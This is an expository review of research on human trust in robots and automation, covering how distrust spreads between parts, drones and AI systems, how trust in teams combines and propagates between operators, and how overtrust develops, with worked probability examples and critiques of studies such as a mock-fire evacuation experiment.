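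Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the jobs are unrelated, which seems too strict. Before the first trial of a new job, a person has no record of the AI doing it, and one company presumably built and tested all three functions. Some carryover is therefore sensible, just as one gripper dropping a block is evidence about another gripper from the same batch. Whether 3 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely an AI's abilities at different jobs are usually related, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

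How quickly people correct the carried-over estimate matters more. Within each job, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required given their own stated expectations. An operator who updates this slowly will stay suspicious of a good part for longer than the evidence justifies. Unjustified confidence will also last longer, because good impressions spread too. If the robot's localisation has been excellent all morning, the operator may start using the gripper with too much trust in it.

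### Fighter pilots and their drones

Most of the evidence so far comes from students and online volunteers. For a 2024 paper called *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere instead tested experienced fighter pilots in an immersive cockpit simulator. According to PsyPost, 13 pilots each flew six scenarios with four simulated drones. In four of the scenarios, one drone made errors.

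The error in Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* was fairly mild. The faulty drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If a pilot didn't report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each scenario, pilots chose one drone to strike a valuable ground target, and rated their trust in the drones and how mentally demanding each one was.

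The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, but it demanded more mental effort than the reliable ones. Trust did not clearly differ between scenarios where all four drones were the same model and scenarios with two each of two models, called SNAKE and LION. PsyPost quotes Lyons as saying that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to care which model they had.

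The study's main strength is its realism, since the pilots did a job close to their own, with other demands on their attention. Their expertise may also explain the result, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the task because it didn't test students in the simulator or pilots on the gauges. Military background alone doesn't seem to prevent the pull-down effect, since a 2019 drone study by Foroughi and colleagues, which Lopez and colleagues cite as a replication of the effect, recruited military cadets.

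The sample was also very small. With 13 people, a standard before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an average drop in trust only if the drop is large, at least about 0.85 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. It would probably not detect a drop half that size, which could still matter on a real mission. Lyons told PsyPost that the findings need replication with other people and in other settings.

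The error was also mild, which is another reason for caution. A drone that briefly falls behind and then catches up gives a pilot little reason to suspect the others, so pilots who reasoned perfectly would also have shown almost no spread of distrust. The choice of drone for the strike is a realistic measure, but it is poor at detecting the pull-down effect, because a pilot who had lost some trust in all four would still choose one of the three that had flown properly.

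The study therefore shows that a large pull-down effect isn't inevitable among experienced operators. Showing that they are immune to it would require testing many more pilots with a more serious fault.

### Damaged members of a swarm

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by reacting to their nearest neighbours, so the operator usually supervises the group rather than each robot. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) varied how many members of a swarm were degraded and asked people online how willing they would be to rely on it. People were less willing to rely on swarms with more degraded members, even after the analysis controlled for how many targets the swarm found. They also thought these swarms were worse at staying together, avoiding obstacles and exploring efficiently.

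Capiola and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust. The result differs from those of the gauge experiments, though, because people rated the swarm rather than its healthy members. Someone could trust each healthy member completely and still rate the swarm lower because it has fewer healthy robots.

People can also be right to lose trust in a swarm faster than its performance drops. A swarm that finds its usual number of targets while a third of its robots are failing has less spare capacity if another breaks down. The robots also react to one another, so a damaged one can make a healthy neighbour less reliable. Capiola and colleagues recommend displays that show both the swarm's health and its performance, so that people don't abandon a swarm that still works or overtrust one that doesn't.

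### From one AI to another

Distrust can also spread between AI systems whose only connection is that they are AI. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and others in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use the others, which the researchers call the "one bad apple" effect. This seemed to happen partly because the poor performance lowered people's belief that humans and AI can do well together.

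How far people generalise from a mistake depends partly on whether an AI or a person made it. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in different settings. An error by an AI affected people's opinions of other AI systems more than a comparable human error affected their opinions of other people. The difference seemed to come from a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. In a study by Manoli and others, which Biswas and colleagues also summarise, people likewise generalised more from one AI's harmful behaviour to all AI than from one person's to all people.

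Whether people are wrong to extend distrust from one machine to others depends on how similar the machines are. If five drones run identical recognition software and one takes a mannequin for a survivor, the other four will probably make the same mistake in the same light. People should then distrust all five almost equally, at least for that kind of image. The error gives them little reason to distrust a drone whose software comes from another company and was trained on different pictures. People who think of all AI as the same will judge the identical drones correctly but trust the other drone too little.

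A person's mistake could also lower trust in a machine. Mehta, Dunbar and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, asked whether an error by a flight crew member would affect airline passengers' trust in the plane's automated parts. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) provides some evidence from another setting, in which people judged a human technician. Among the 219 participants whose technician had AI support, poor performance lowered all three measures of trust in the technician but had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the two as a team.

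That pattern makes sense if people think the technician and the AI fail for different reasons. But the technician's mistakes probably make the team worse, so it is surprising that they had no clear effect on trust in the team. The study may have been too small to detect one.

### Averages can hide opposite reactions

So far the results are averages over many people, and the people may not all react in the same way. Hyesun Chung and X. Jessie Yang examined this in a 2026 paper in the journal *Human Factors*. Their participants judged one automated teammate in the presence of another. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) reports that they found three patterns:

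- Assimilation means that trust in one teammate moves towards trust in the other, so a good one loses trust beside a bad one.
- Contrast means that it moves away, so the good one gains trust.
- People with no bias judge each teammate by its own record.

All three patterns occurred, and assimilation was more common than contrast.

An average change in trust can hide large losses among individual operators. Suppose 100 operators each have a perfect sensor and a faulty gripper. Because of the gripper, 50 of them lower their rating of the sensor by 12 points, 30 don't change it, and 20 raise it by 15. The average rating drops by only 3 points, but half of the operators now undertrust the sensor by enough that it could affect a rescue.

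An average near zero is even harder to interpret. The pilots' result could mean that all 13 judged each drone on its own, or that some lost trust in the good drones while others gained it. Similarly, the mixing weight of 0.45 estimated from Ross's data may not describe many of the participants, since some may have ignored the other aid and others may have hardly distinguished the two.

Individual ratings are also easy to overinterpret, because people don't give exactly the same rating every time. Suppose every operator has the same true reaction, a drop of 3 points, and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher counted any change of 2 points or less in either direction as no bias, about 54% of the operators would seem to show assimilation, 31% contrast and 15% no bias, even though their true reactions were identical. To tell real differences from chance,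 researchers need to test each person several times, since somebody with a real bias should show it repeatedly.

Earlier work makes real differences between people plausible. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) sorted 130 people into three types by how their trust in a single threat detector changed over time. K-means clustering, the method it used, always produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, so the number three means little by itself. But Guo and Yang's drone study also found people whose trust changed in quite different ways.

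If operators really do differ in how they react, a single remedy could help some and harm others. A display that stressed how unlike the sensor and the gripper are might correct operators who let distrust spread from one to the other, but it might also lead operators who already contrast the two to overtrust the sensor. A trainer would therefore need to find out how each operator reacts, for example by staging several gripper failures in practice and asking how much the operator trusts the sensor before and after each one.

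## How do judgements of separate parts and robots combine into trust in the whole?

Some decisions require a judgement of the whole robot or team. An operator with separate opinions of a robot's sensor and gripper must still decide whether to send the robot into a building. A rescue commander must decide whether several robots and operators can do the job together.

### The same fault three times, or three different faults

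Suppose the search robot fails 12 times in 60 missions. If the gripper caused all 12 failures, the operator can do the gripping by remote control and leave the rest to the robot. If the gripper, the planner and the localisation caused four failures each, taking over the gripper prevents only four. An operator has a good reason to prefer the robot with one bad part because it is easier to work with, even though both robots fail equally often.

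Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested whether people react differently to repeated failures than to varied ones. Each of 54 people, mostly students and university staff, solved six tangram puzzles with a robot, taking turns to place pieces on a printed outline. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it had picked something up. It made the same mistake all three times for 18 people, and each mistake once for the other 36.

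On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust fell from 6.66 after the faultless first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. After that, trust did not differ significantly between repeated and varied failures. People thought the robot was less intelligent if its second failure was of a new kind, but this difference had disappeared by the third failure. The second-failure difference barely reached significance and was one of four such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

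Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people blame repeated failures on one subsystem and see varied failures as a sign of wider trouble. That is plausible, but the trust ratings covered only how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the whole robot seemed, so somebody who thought it was a good robot with a bad gripper couldn't express that. In the written answers, one person said a failed grasp could pass for a mechanical issue, while another said it "made the robot look like it was broken". A third saw the robot misplace a piece and thought they had misread the puzzle themselves.

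The robot's reaction to its failures had a clearer effect. Each participant saw it ignore one failure, apologise vaguely for another and ask for help, and correctly explain the third. When it explained a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, it also corrected the mistake. After these two kinds of failure, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the problem than if it ignored it, but they did not trust it significantly more after a full explanation than after a vague apology. After a freeze, its reaction made no clear difference.

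The message "something might have gone wrong" may restore as much trust as "my gripper didn't close", but the second is more useful to our operator because only it identifies what to take over.

### Did the robot finish the job?

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured people's confidence in a robot by having them bet on it. The 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

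The first video showed a failure, a failure followed at once by a success, or a plain success. The table shows the average change in score from before this video to after it:

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
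| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Put the bottle in the bin at the first attempt | – | +1.31 |

Physical slips and freezes seemed to do the most harm, and wrong choices the least. But with only about 30 people per video, the differences between the failures fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The thermos result is also a special case, because 42% of the people who saw that mistake thought the robot had succeeded. When the robot went on to finish the job, whether or how it had failed first no longer made a detectable difference.

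Whether the robot finishes the job seems to affect overall judgements more than which part failed. In both studies, the robot froze for 15 seconds. The tangram robot then placed its piece, and players ranked freezing as the least serious failure. The arm in the videos gave up and returned to its resting position, and viewers marked it down heavily. When the arm instead binned the bottle after freezing, its score rose about as much as if it had never frozen. An operator who judges by the outcome could easily dismiss a localisation fault on a mission that happened to end well.

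Confidence also recovered quickly. After the first video, everybody watched the robot succeed twice more and then made a final judgement, this time with no money at stake. About 95% preferred the robot to the coin with a confidence of at least 3. The average score was 3.88 among people whose first video had ended in failure and 4.58 among the rest. Even those who had seen it fail trusted the robot more than they had before seeing it do anything.

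Trust may have recovered too much. Someone who initially considers every level of reliability equally likely and then sees one failure and two successes should put the chance of another success at 60%, which is better than chance but doesn't justify high confidence. One participant reasoned that two successes meant the robot had overcome the error, but if a loose cable caused the error, it could happen again on the next lift.

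Some participants judged the robot's abilities separately. One who had watched it put the stapler in the bin believed it could move things but doubted it would pick the right one. Others misidentified the fault. When asked whether the robot had difficulty physically moving the bottle, 29% of all participants gave an answer that didn't match their video, mostly because they mistook freezes and wrong choices for physical trouble. An operator who made this mistake might take over a working gripper and leave faulty recognition software to choose what to lift.

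The two studies therefore provide mixed evidence on whether people trace a failure to one part or think less of the whole robot. People notice different kinds of failure, but they can misidentify the cause, and an unfinished job lowers their opinion of the robot as a whole. Neither study collected separate trust ratings for the parts, so neither can show how much of the lost trust was specific to the part that failed.

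### When one robot advises and another acts

Robots can also depend on one another. A drone might search for survivors from the air and direct a ground robot to them. If the rescue fails, either robot could be at fault.

Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer*, studied a small version of this problem in which participants completed three drawings with two robots. NAO, a humanoid, made suggestions, and Franka, a robotic arm, did the drawing. The researchers varied how accurate NAO's suggestions were and how reliably Franka worked.

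Accurate advice from NAO raised people's trust in both robots, but inaccurate advice did not change their trust in the arm. The arm's reliability had no significant effect on whether people followed NAO's suggestions. When both robots performed badly, people relied on them less, took longer to decide and were less satisfied with the task.

This asymmetry is partly reasonable. Suppose the advice is right 80% of the time, the arm draws correctly 90% of the time, and a drawing succeeds only if both do. Then 28% of drawings fail. When a drawing fails, there is a 71% chance (0.20 / 0.28) that the advice was wrong and a 36% chance (0.10 / 0.28) that the arm made an error. These add up to more than 100% because sometimes both are at fault. If the operator discovers that the advice was wrong, the chance that the arm also made an error drops back to its usual 10%. The bad advice is enough to explain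 the failure, so the operator has no reason to trust the arm less.

The extra trust in the arm after good advice is harder to justify. A successful drawing shows that both robots worked, but a good suggestion alone is no evidence that the arm draws well. In a rescue, a drone that gives excellent directions could lead the operator to trust the ground robot's gripper too much.

Hei and colleagues' result differs from the pull-down effect among aids that work side by side. Perhaps people find it easier to assign blame when they can see that one robot chose what to draw and the other drew it. A small loss of trust in the arm could also have gone undetected.

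### Average, weakest member or product

Researchers have also begun to model how trust in a team depends on trust in its individual members. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) presents such a model and validates a questionnaire, and *From Parts to Whole* (2025) covers systems that include both people and AI.

An operator could combine the separate judgements by any of several simple rules. Suppose two drones each search half of a site, and the operator's trust is 0.90 in a good drone and 0.60 in a poor one. The table shows the resulting trust in a pair of good drones, a pair of poor drones and a mixed pair. The last column shows where trust in the mixed pair falls between trust in the poor pair (0%) and trust in the good pair (100%).

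| Rule | Two good drones | One of each | Two poor drones | Position of mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Average with 80% of the weight on the weaker drone | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 20% |
| Weakest member | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Multiplication | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 40% |

If we treat trust as an estimated chance of success, multiplication is correct here as long as the search needs both drones and they fail independently. If either drone could search the whole site alone, the mixed pair's chance of success would be 1 − 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.96, which is higher than any of the four rules gives. The right calculation depends on how the robots share the work, so an operator who used the same rule for every team would misjudge many of them.

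The evidence doesn't yet show which rule people use for teams. In the closest experiments, which Nilsson and colleagues ran with marbles, a weighted average like the one in the second row fitted most students' answers better than multiplication did. The weighted average is therefore the best guess for now, but those students estimated the probability of two independent draws, and somebody who rates a team may also consider how well its members work together.

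Better evidence could come from experiments that include good, poor and mixed pairs. Chung and colleagues did this with 30 teams of two people and two software agents that moved coloured blocks. Each agent was either perfectly reliable or 50% reliable. Participants rated their trust in every teammate and in the team after each trial. If people judge a team by its weakest member, they should trust the mixed team no more than the team with two poor agents. If they average, their trust in the mixed team should be about halfway between their trust in the other two. Averaging and multiplication are harder to tell apart because their predictions, 50% and 40%, are close, but only multiplication predicts that people will trust a team of two good agents less than they trust either agent alone.

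A rule that treats all members alike may also fail once a team includes people. Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human leaders each directed one person and two software agents. Leaders' trust in the person stayed stable, but their trust in the agents fell when the agents had low ability, and fell more when they had low integrity (roughly, when they didn't act in good faith). Leaders gave people some trust from the start because people can adapt, but judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience. A poor result might therefore lower trust in a team more if a machine caused it than if a person did.

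### Learning from a colleague

When several operators share robots, they learn much of what they know about a particular robot from each other. For example, a colleague might tell an operator starting a shift that the second drone has been failing to detect people all morning. *Enabling Team of Teams* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) introduced the Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP) model to describe this. The model distinguishes direct experience, which comes from working with a robot, from indirect experience, which comes from learning how much a colleague trusts it.

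The model builds on the Beta model, in which trust is a / (a + b). Direct experience works as before, with a success adding w_s to a and a failure adding w_f to b. For indirect experience, let T be the operator's current trust in the robot, C the colleague's trust in it, and K the operator's trust in the colleague. If the colleague trusts the robot more than the operator does,

new a = old a + v_s × K × (C − T)

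If the colleague trusts it less,

new b = old b + v_f × K × (T − C)

The weights v_s and v_f represent how strongly the operator reacts to good and bad opinions. A colleague's opinion has a larger effect when it differs more from the operator's own and when the operator trusts the colleague more. It has no effect if the two opinions already agree.

Suppose the operator starts with a = 8 and b = 2, so that trust in the drone is 0.80. Let w_f be 5 and let both v_s and v_f be 10 (all invented values). A colleague whom the operator trusts at 0.90 says that their own trust in the drone is only 0.50. This adds 10 × 0.90 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 2.7 to b, and trust falls to 8 / 12.7 = 0.63. The table compares this with other things that could have happened instead, each from the same starting point:

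| Event | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| The operator sees the drone fail | 8 | 7 | 0.53 |
| A trusted colleague (K = 0.90) puts trust at 0.50 | 8 | 4.7 | 0.63 |
| A less trusted colleague (K = 0.30) puts trust at 0.50 | 8 | 2.9 | 0.73 |
| A trusted colleague (K = 0.90) puts trust at 0.95 | 9.35 | 2 | 0.82 |

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people, each of which did a search and detection task with two drones. The full model did significantly better than a version that used only direct experience.

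Some of that improvement could come from the model's extra weights, which let it fit each person's ratings more closely. The model also assumes that colleagues report their trust honestly, but an operator who wants a different drone or is embarrassed about a crash may not.

Another weakness is that the model counts every conversation as new experience. If the trusted colleague in the example repeats the same low opinion twice more, the operator's trust falls from 0.63 to 0.58 and then to 0.55, although nobody has seen the drone do anything new. The colleague's evidence should count only once. In a larger team, an operator might hear about one failure from three people and take it for three failures. The test with pairs couldn't show whether real operators make this mistake.

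### Friends and strangers

If the model is right about K, opinions should spread more strongly between people who trust each other. The 2025 experiment in *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* could test this. In it, 64 people worked in pairs of friends or strangers over 15 sessions, with two drones of different reliability. Participants rated their trust both in drones they had worked with and in drones they knew only through their partner.

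Trust in the drones spread from one partner to the other in pairs of friends and in pairs of strangers. Friends trusted each other substantially more than strangers did, but trust in the drones did not spread significantly more between friends.

This result doesn't refute the TIP model. If friends trusted each other at 0.90 and strangers at 0.70, a given difference of opinion would have only 1.29 times as much effect between friends. An experiment with 32 pairs could easily miss that difference. People may also distinguish between trusting a friend and trusting the friend's judgement of a drone. The TIP model concerns the second kind of trust, so a questionnaire about general trust in the partner may measure the wrong thing.

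### Why operators may never agree

In the TIP model, operators who use the same drones and talk to each other can still end up with different levels of trust, even if the drones' reliability never changes. Suppose two operators use a drone that is 90% reliable. The first has the weights from the earlier Beta example (2 for a success and 5 for a failure), and the second gives both a weight of 2. If they never talk, the first operator's trust settles at 0.78 and the second's at 0.90. If they compare opinions after every trial, with K at 0.80 and v_s and v_f at 10, they settle at about 0.80 and 0.82.

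Talking has almost closed the gap, but the second operator, who had the correct figure, now undertrusts the drone by 0.08, while the first has improved by only 0.02.

In other circumstances, operators' levels of trust can diverge. Renata and Lee (2026), in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, simulated teams whose members used automation, took turns and talked to each other. The members' trust did not converge over time, which the researchers say is consistent with data from human participants. Small differences could lead to quite different final levels of trust. They point out that most studies last only hours or days, so the assumption that trust converges may not hold on long missions such as deep-space exploration.

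This could happen under the Beta model, for example. Suppose two operators both start at 0.80, have weights of 2 and 5, and stop using a drone when their trust falls below 0.60. The first operator's drone fails on the first trial. Trust drops to 0.53, so the operator stops using the drone and, with no further experience of it, never revises the low opinion. The second operator sees two successes before the first failure. Trust then drops only to 0.63, so this operator keeps using the drone, and trust gradually approaches 0.78 unless more early failures follow. The timing of the first failure can produce this difference even if the drones are identical and the operators learn in the same way.

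An operator who has stopped using a drone can learn about its later successes only from somebody else. Renata and Lee therefore suggest structured debriefs or shared displays of how the automation has performed. Unlike a conversation about trust, a display of the drone's actual record would also correct two operators who agree on a wrong estimate.

Chung and colleagues found that teams whose members agreed more closely in their trust ratings finished their tasks faster. Agreement may help people coordinate, for example because they don't argue about which agent to use. But the finding is a correlation, and people also have fewer reasons to disagree when their team is doing well.

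## How does overtrust develop?

Operators who agree about a machine may all trust it too much. If the machine rarely fails, or fails without anyone noticing, they seldom see failures that would lower their trust. People in experiments often underestimated the single aids they used, but those aids failed often, and in many of the experiments people learned of the failures at once.

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, calculate the risk of trusting somebody by multiplying each possible loss by its probability. The same idea shows when a machine is worth checking. Let p be the chance that it has failed, L the loss if nobody notices, and c the cost of a check. If a check always finds the failure in time, the operator should check when

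p × L > c

Suppose the thermal sensor fails on 2% of scans, an unnoticed failure wastes 100 minutes of searching in the wrong place, and a check takes one minute. Skipping the check loses two minutes on average, so the operator should check. An operator who believes that the sensor fails on only 0.5% of scans expects to lose half a minute and doesn't check, which is overtrust. Another operator knows the true rate but is so busy that a check would delay other work by three minutes, so this operator is right not to check. Researchers who record only behaviour can't distinguish between these two cases.

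### Leaving people only the monitoring

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, described the basic problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate most of the work and leave people the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator then has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Monitoring is exhausting, and people who no longer do the work get out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that these operators need more training than before, because their interventions are rare but crucial.

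Suppose the search robot's gripper jams badly enough to need remote handling in one mission in 100. At three missions a week, the operator will have to handle a jam remotely about once every eight months, each time during a real rescue.

Bainbridge's argument concerns skill and attention more than trust, but it suggests how overreliance could grow. In Lee's simulated plant, people tended to leave a task to the machine when they trusted it more than themselves. An operator whose remote-handling skills decline might therefore leave more to the automatic gripper, even if their trust in it has not grown, and so get even less practice. This loop is an inference from two separate lines of work.

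### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first evidence that automation complacency harms performance. In the study, 40 people did four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants were supposed to catch those. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

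After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. They could evidently spot the failures, but didn't do so reliably when they also had to fly the aircraft and manage its fuel.

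A good record can't be the whole explanation, because some of the constant routines were always poor. Perhaps people have no reason to reconsider how closely they watch a machine that always behaves the same way, but do have one when a machine gets worse every 20 minutes.

Missed failures also don't prove that people trusted the routine too much. Someone with three jobs has to neglect each of them some of the time and will miss things even if they divide their attention perfectly. The group with variable reliability caught more failures while doing the same three jobs, so it was possible to do better. But to call the others complacent, one would also want to know how often they should have looked at the gauges, and whether looking more often would have made their flying worse.

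### Too busy to check

A later experiment varied workload as well as reliability. Forty-eight people watched video from a simulated ground vehicle and looked for insurgents. An automated aid marked each person on a map as an insurgent or not, and participants accepted or rejected each marking. The aid was right 93%, 75% or 55% of the time, depending on the group. Everybody did the search once on its own and once while also answering radio messages addressed to a particular call sign. The researchers predicted that people would trust the least reliable aid appropriately when they only had to search, but would overtrust it and rely on it too much when they also had to handle the radio.

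| Actual reliability | Average estimate | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 84% | 3.7 |
| 75% | 64% | 2.5 |
| 55% | 60% | 2.0 |

People slightly overestimated the worst aid and underestimated the other two. They didn't clearly distinguish the 55% aid from the 75% one in either their estimates or their trust.

The predicted overtrust didn't appear, because the radio task increased reliance without changing trust or the estimates of reliability. People agreed with the 55% aid 7.4 times on average when they only had to search, and 8.5 times when they also had the radio task. In the checking rule, the radio task seems to have raised c without changing p.

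It is doubtful that this was even overreliance. The worst aid made seven errors, which at 55% reliability implies about 16 markings, nine of them correct. Someone who made no mistakes would therefore have agreed with it nine times, more than the average in either condition. The radio task also had no significant effect on how well people searched. It wasn't very demanding, raising average workload ratings only from 26 to 29, and the researchers thought a harder or longer task might have had larger effects. The reported statistics suggest that the analyses of trust and reliance included only 36 of the 48 participants.

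### Three weeks without a problem

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied trust over a longer imagined period. They asked 110 people, mostly students and graduates, to imagine going on safari for 28 days while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they could take a jungle trip or drive to a village to check whether the robot had fed the cat. The jungle trip came with pictures and interesting facts, and the drive came with a deliberately boring video. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth, and the cat died if the participant spent all three of those days in the jungle.

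| | Trust (0 to 10) | Checks per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4 (failures) | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 died. Pet owners lost slightly fewer (51%, against 63% for other people), but that could be chance.

Most of the rise in trust came very early. Participants saw the result of a feeding only on the days they checked, so on average they had seen about three feedings when trust reached 7.2, and about eight by the end of the third week. Eight successes are too few to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a robot that fails on three days in ten.

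Whether this was overtrust depends on the definition. Ullrich and colleagues count people as overtrusting if they used the robot when it was going to fail, which judges the decision by its outcome. They acknowledge the objection that anybody would trust a machine with such a good record. A jammed feeder stays jammed until somebody fixes it, so failures on consecutive days are not independent. If they were, three in a row would be very unlikely, and going to the jungle would be a reasonable choice. Checking every third day would have saved every cat, but people would have had to give up a third of their jungle trips. By the third week people were checking about that often on average, which would have been enough if everybody had spaced their checks evenly.

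But this is an average, and some people probably checked regularly while others hardly ever did. If everybody had checked at random on a third of days, only about 30% would have missed all three failures, whereas 58% of the cats died.

The study had no group whose robot failed now and then from the start, so it can't show that the clean record caused the drop in checking. People may have got tired of the car video. Another limitation is that the cat was imaginary. Ullrich and colleagues suggest several psychological causes that they didn't test. One is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Another is wishful thinking, in which somebody who wants to see the jungle has a motive to believe that the robot works. A boring drive would then lower a person's estimate of the chance of failure, although the robot fails just as often when the drive is interesting.

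Checking less can also make a machine look better than it is. Suppose a feeder fails on 6% of days, and its owner checks it on half of all days and counts every unchecked day as a success. The owner will see failures on about 3% of days. If this reassures the owner, who then halves the checks again, the apparent failure rate drops to about 1.5%. This effect depends on people counting that way, and the feeding experiment couldn't test for it because the robot didn't fail until the last week.

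### Good reviews and the belief that machines don't err

Before the safari, participants also read customer reviews of the robot and watched it prepare a meal. Half read enthusiastic reviews and half read disappointed ones. The demonstration also went well for half and badly for the other half. Good reviews raised initial trust only from 4.7 to 5.3, and the difference was gone after a week. A good demonstration raised it from 3.5 to 6.5, but the gap shrank to 0.8 after a week. Neither the reviews nor the demonstration had a clear effect on how often people checked or how many cats died.

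This fits Barg-Walkow and Rogers's finding that people who were given an overstated reliability figure soon corrected for it. Telling people that a system is highly reliable therefore seems to be a weak cause of overtrust, except perhaps for parts that rarely fail.

Some people may need no advertising to overtrust a machine because they already assume that machines don't make mistakes, a belief researchers call the perfect automation schema. This belief should lead them to trust a new machine too much and then lose trust sharply at the first visible error. Two findings hint at this pattern. After the feeder failed, people who had read good reviews trusted it less than those who had read bad ones (3.0 against 3.9). *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015) reports that participants in pilot studies with robots that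 guide people through buildings generally accepted guidance but quickly rejected a robot that did something unexpected.

Neither result is strong evidence for the belief. Ordinary surprise, as in the delta rule, also makes trust fall further when it starts higher, and an average initial rating of 5 out of 10 doesn't suggest that people expected the feeder to be perfect.

### Robots that give instructions

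A robot's appearance or manner may also lead people to follow it. *Overtrusting robots*, which proposes a research agenda, assumes that human-likeness invites a different kind of trust than people have in a factory arm, but does not report a test of this. Experiments on obedience are more informative. In one described by Wagner and colleagues, people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video. In another, people carried out a robot's odd requests even after it had made errors.

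They also describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked people to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and people who were alone did so about 80% of the time if it was disguised as a food delivery robot. Of the 15 people who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. Those 13 people can hardly have trusted the robot, so people sometimes comply with a robot for reasons other than trust.

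### Following a robot that has already failed

The best-known experiment on overtrust in robots is a mock fire staged by researchers at Georgia Tech, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). An experimenter secretly controlled a robot that led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or after circling in another room. While the participant read an article and completed a survey, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarms. Participants who opened the door found the robot outside. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, it was now lit with red LEDs and pointed with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway participants had entered through had exit signs and was in another direction.

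All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. Paul Robinette, who ran the study, said, "We absolutely didn't expect this." Further tests used other kinds of failure, and in some cases the experimenter said that the robot was broken. Across all the tests, 27 of the 29 people who had seen a failure followed the robot or stayed with it, as did all 13 who hadn't. Robinette's count in R&D World differs by one person, with 37 following the robot, two waiting with it and three leaving by the marked exit.

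The result was surprising because the same group's virtual studies had found the opposite. Robinette and colleagues asked online participants to find their way out of two simulated mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a guide robot, which could be fast, be slow or stop before reaching the exit. When the task was described as an emergency they would survive only by getting out in time, one failure reduced the number who chose the robot for the second maze by 50%. When participants were instead offered a bonus of up to $1 for speed, the drop was only 30%, although they still reported less trust. Comments suggested that participants offered the bonus considered a bad guide better than none.

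A later virtual study was closer to the mock fire. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, had 480 people follow a robot to a meeting room in a simulated office. For half of them, it first walked a figure of eight around another office. An alarm then gave them 40 seconds to get out. The robot either led the way to an exit or pointed to a second robot further along, which pointed to a third. In half of the conditions, a crowd ran in the opposite direction. The table shows how many people followed the robot's guidance, with about 60 people behind each figure:

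| Guidance | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Robot leads, crowd goes the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Robots point, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Robots point, crowd goes the other way | 2% | 3% |

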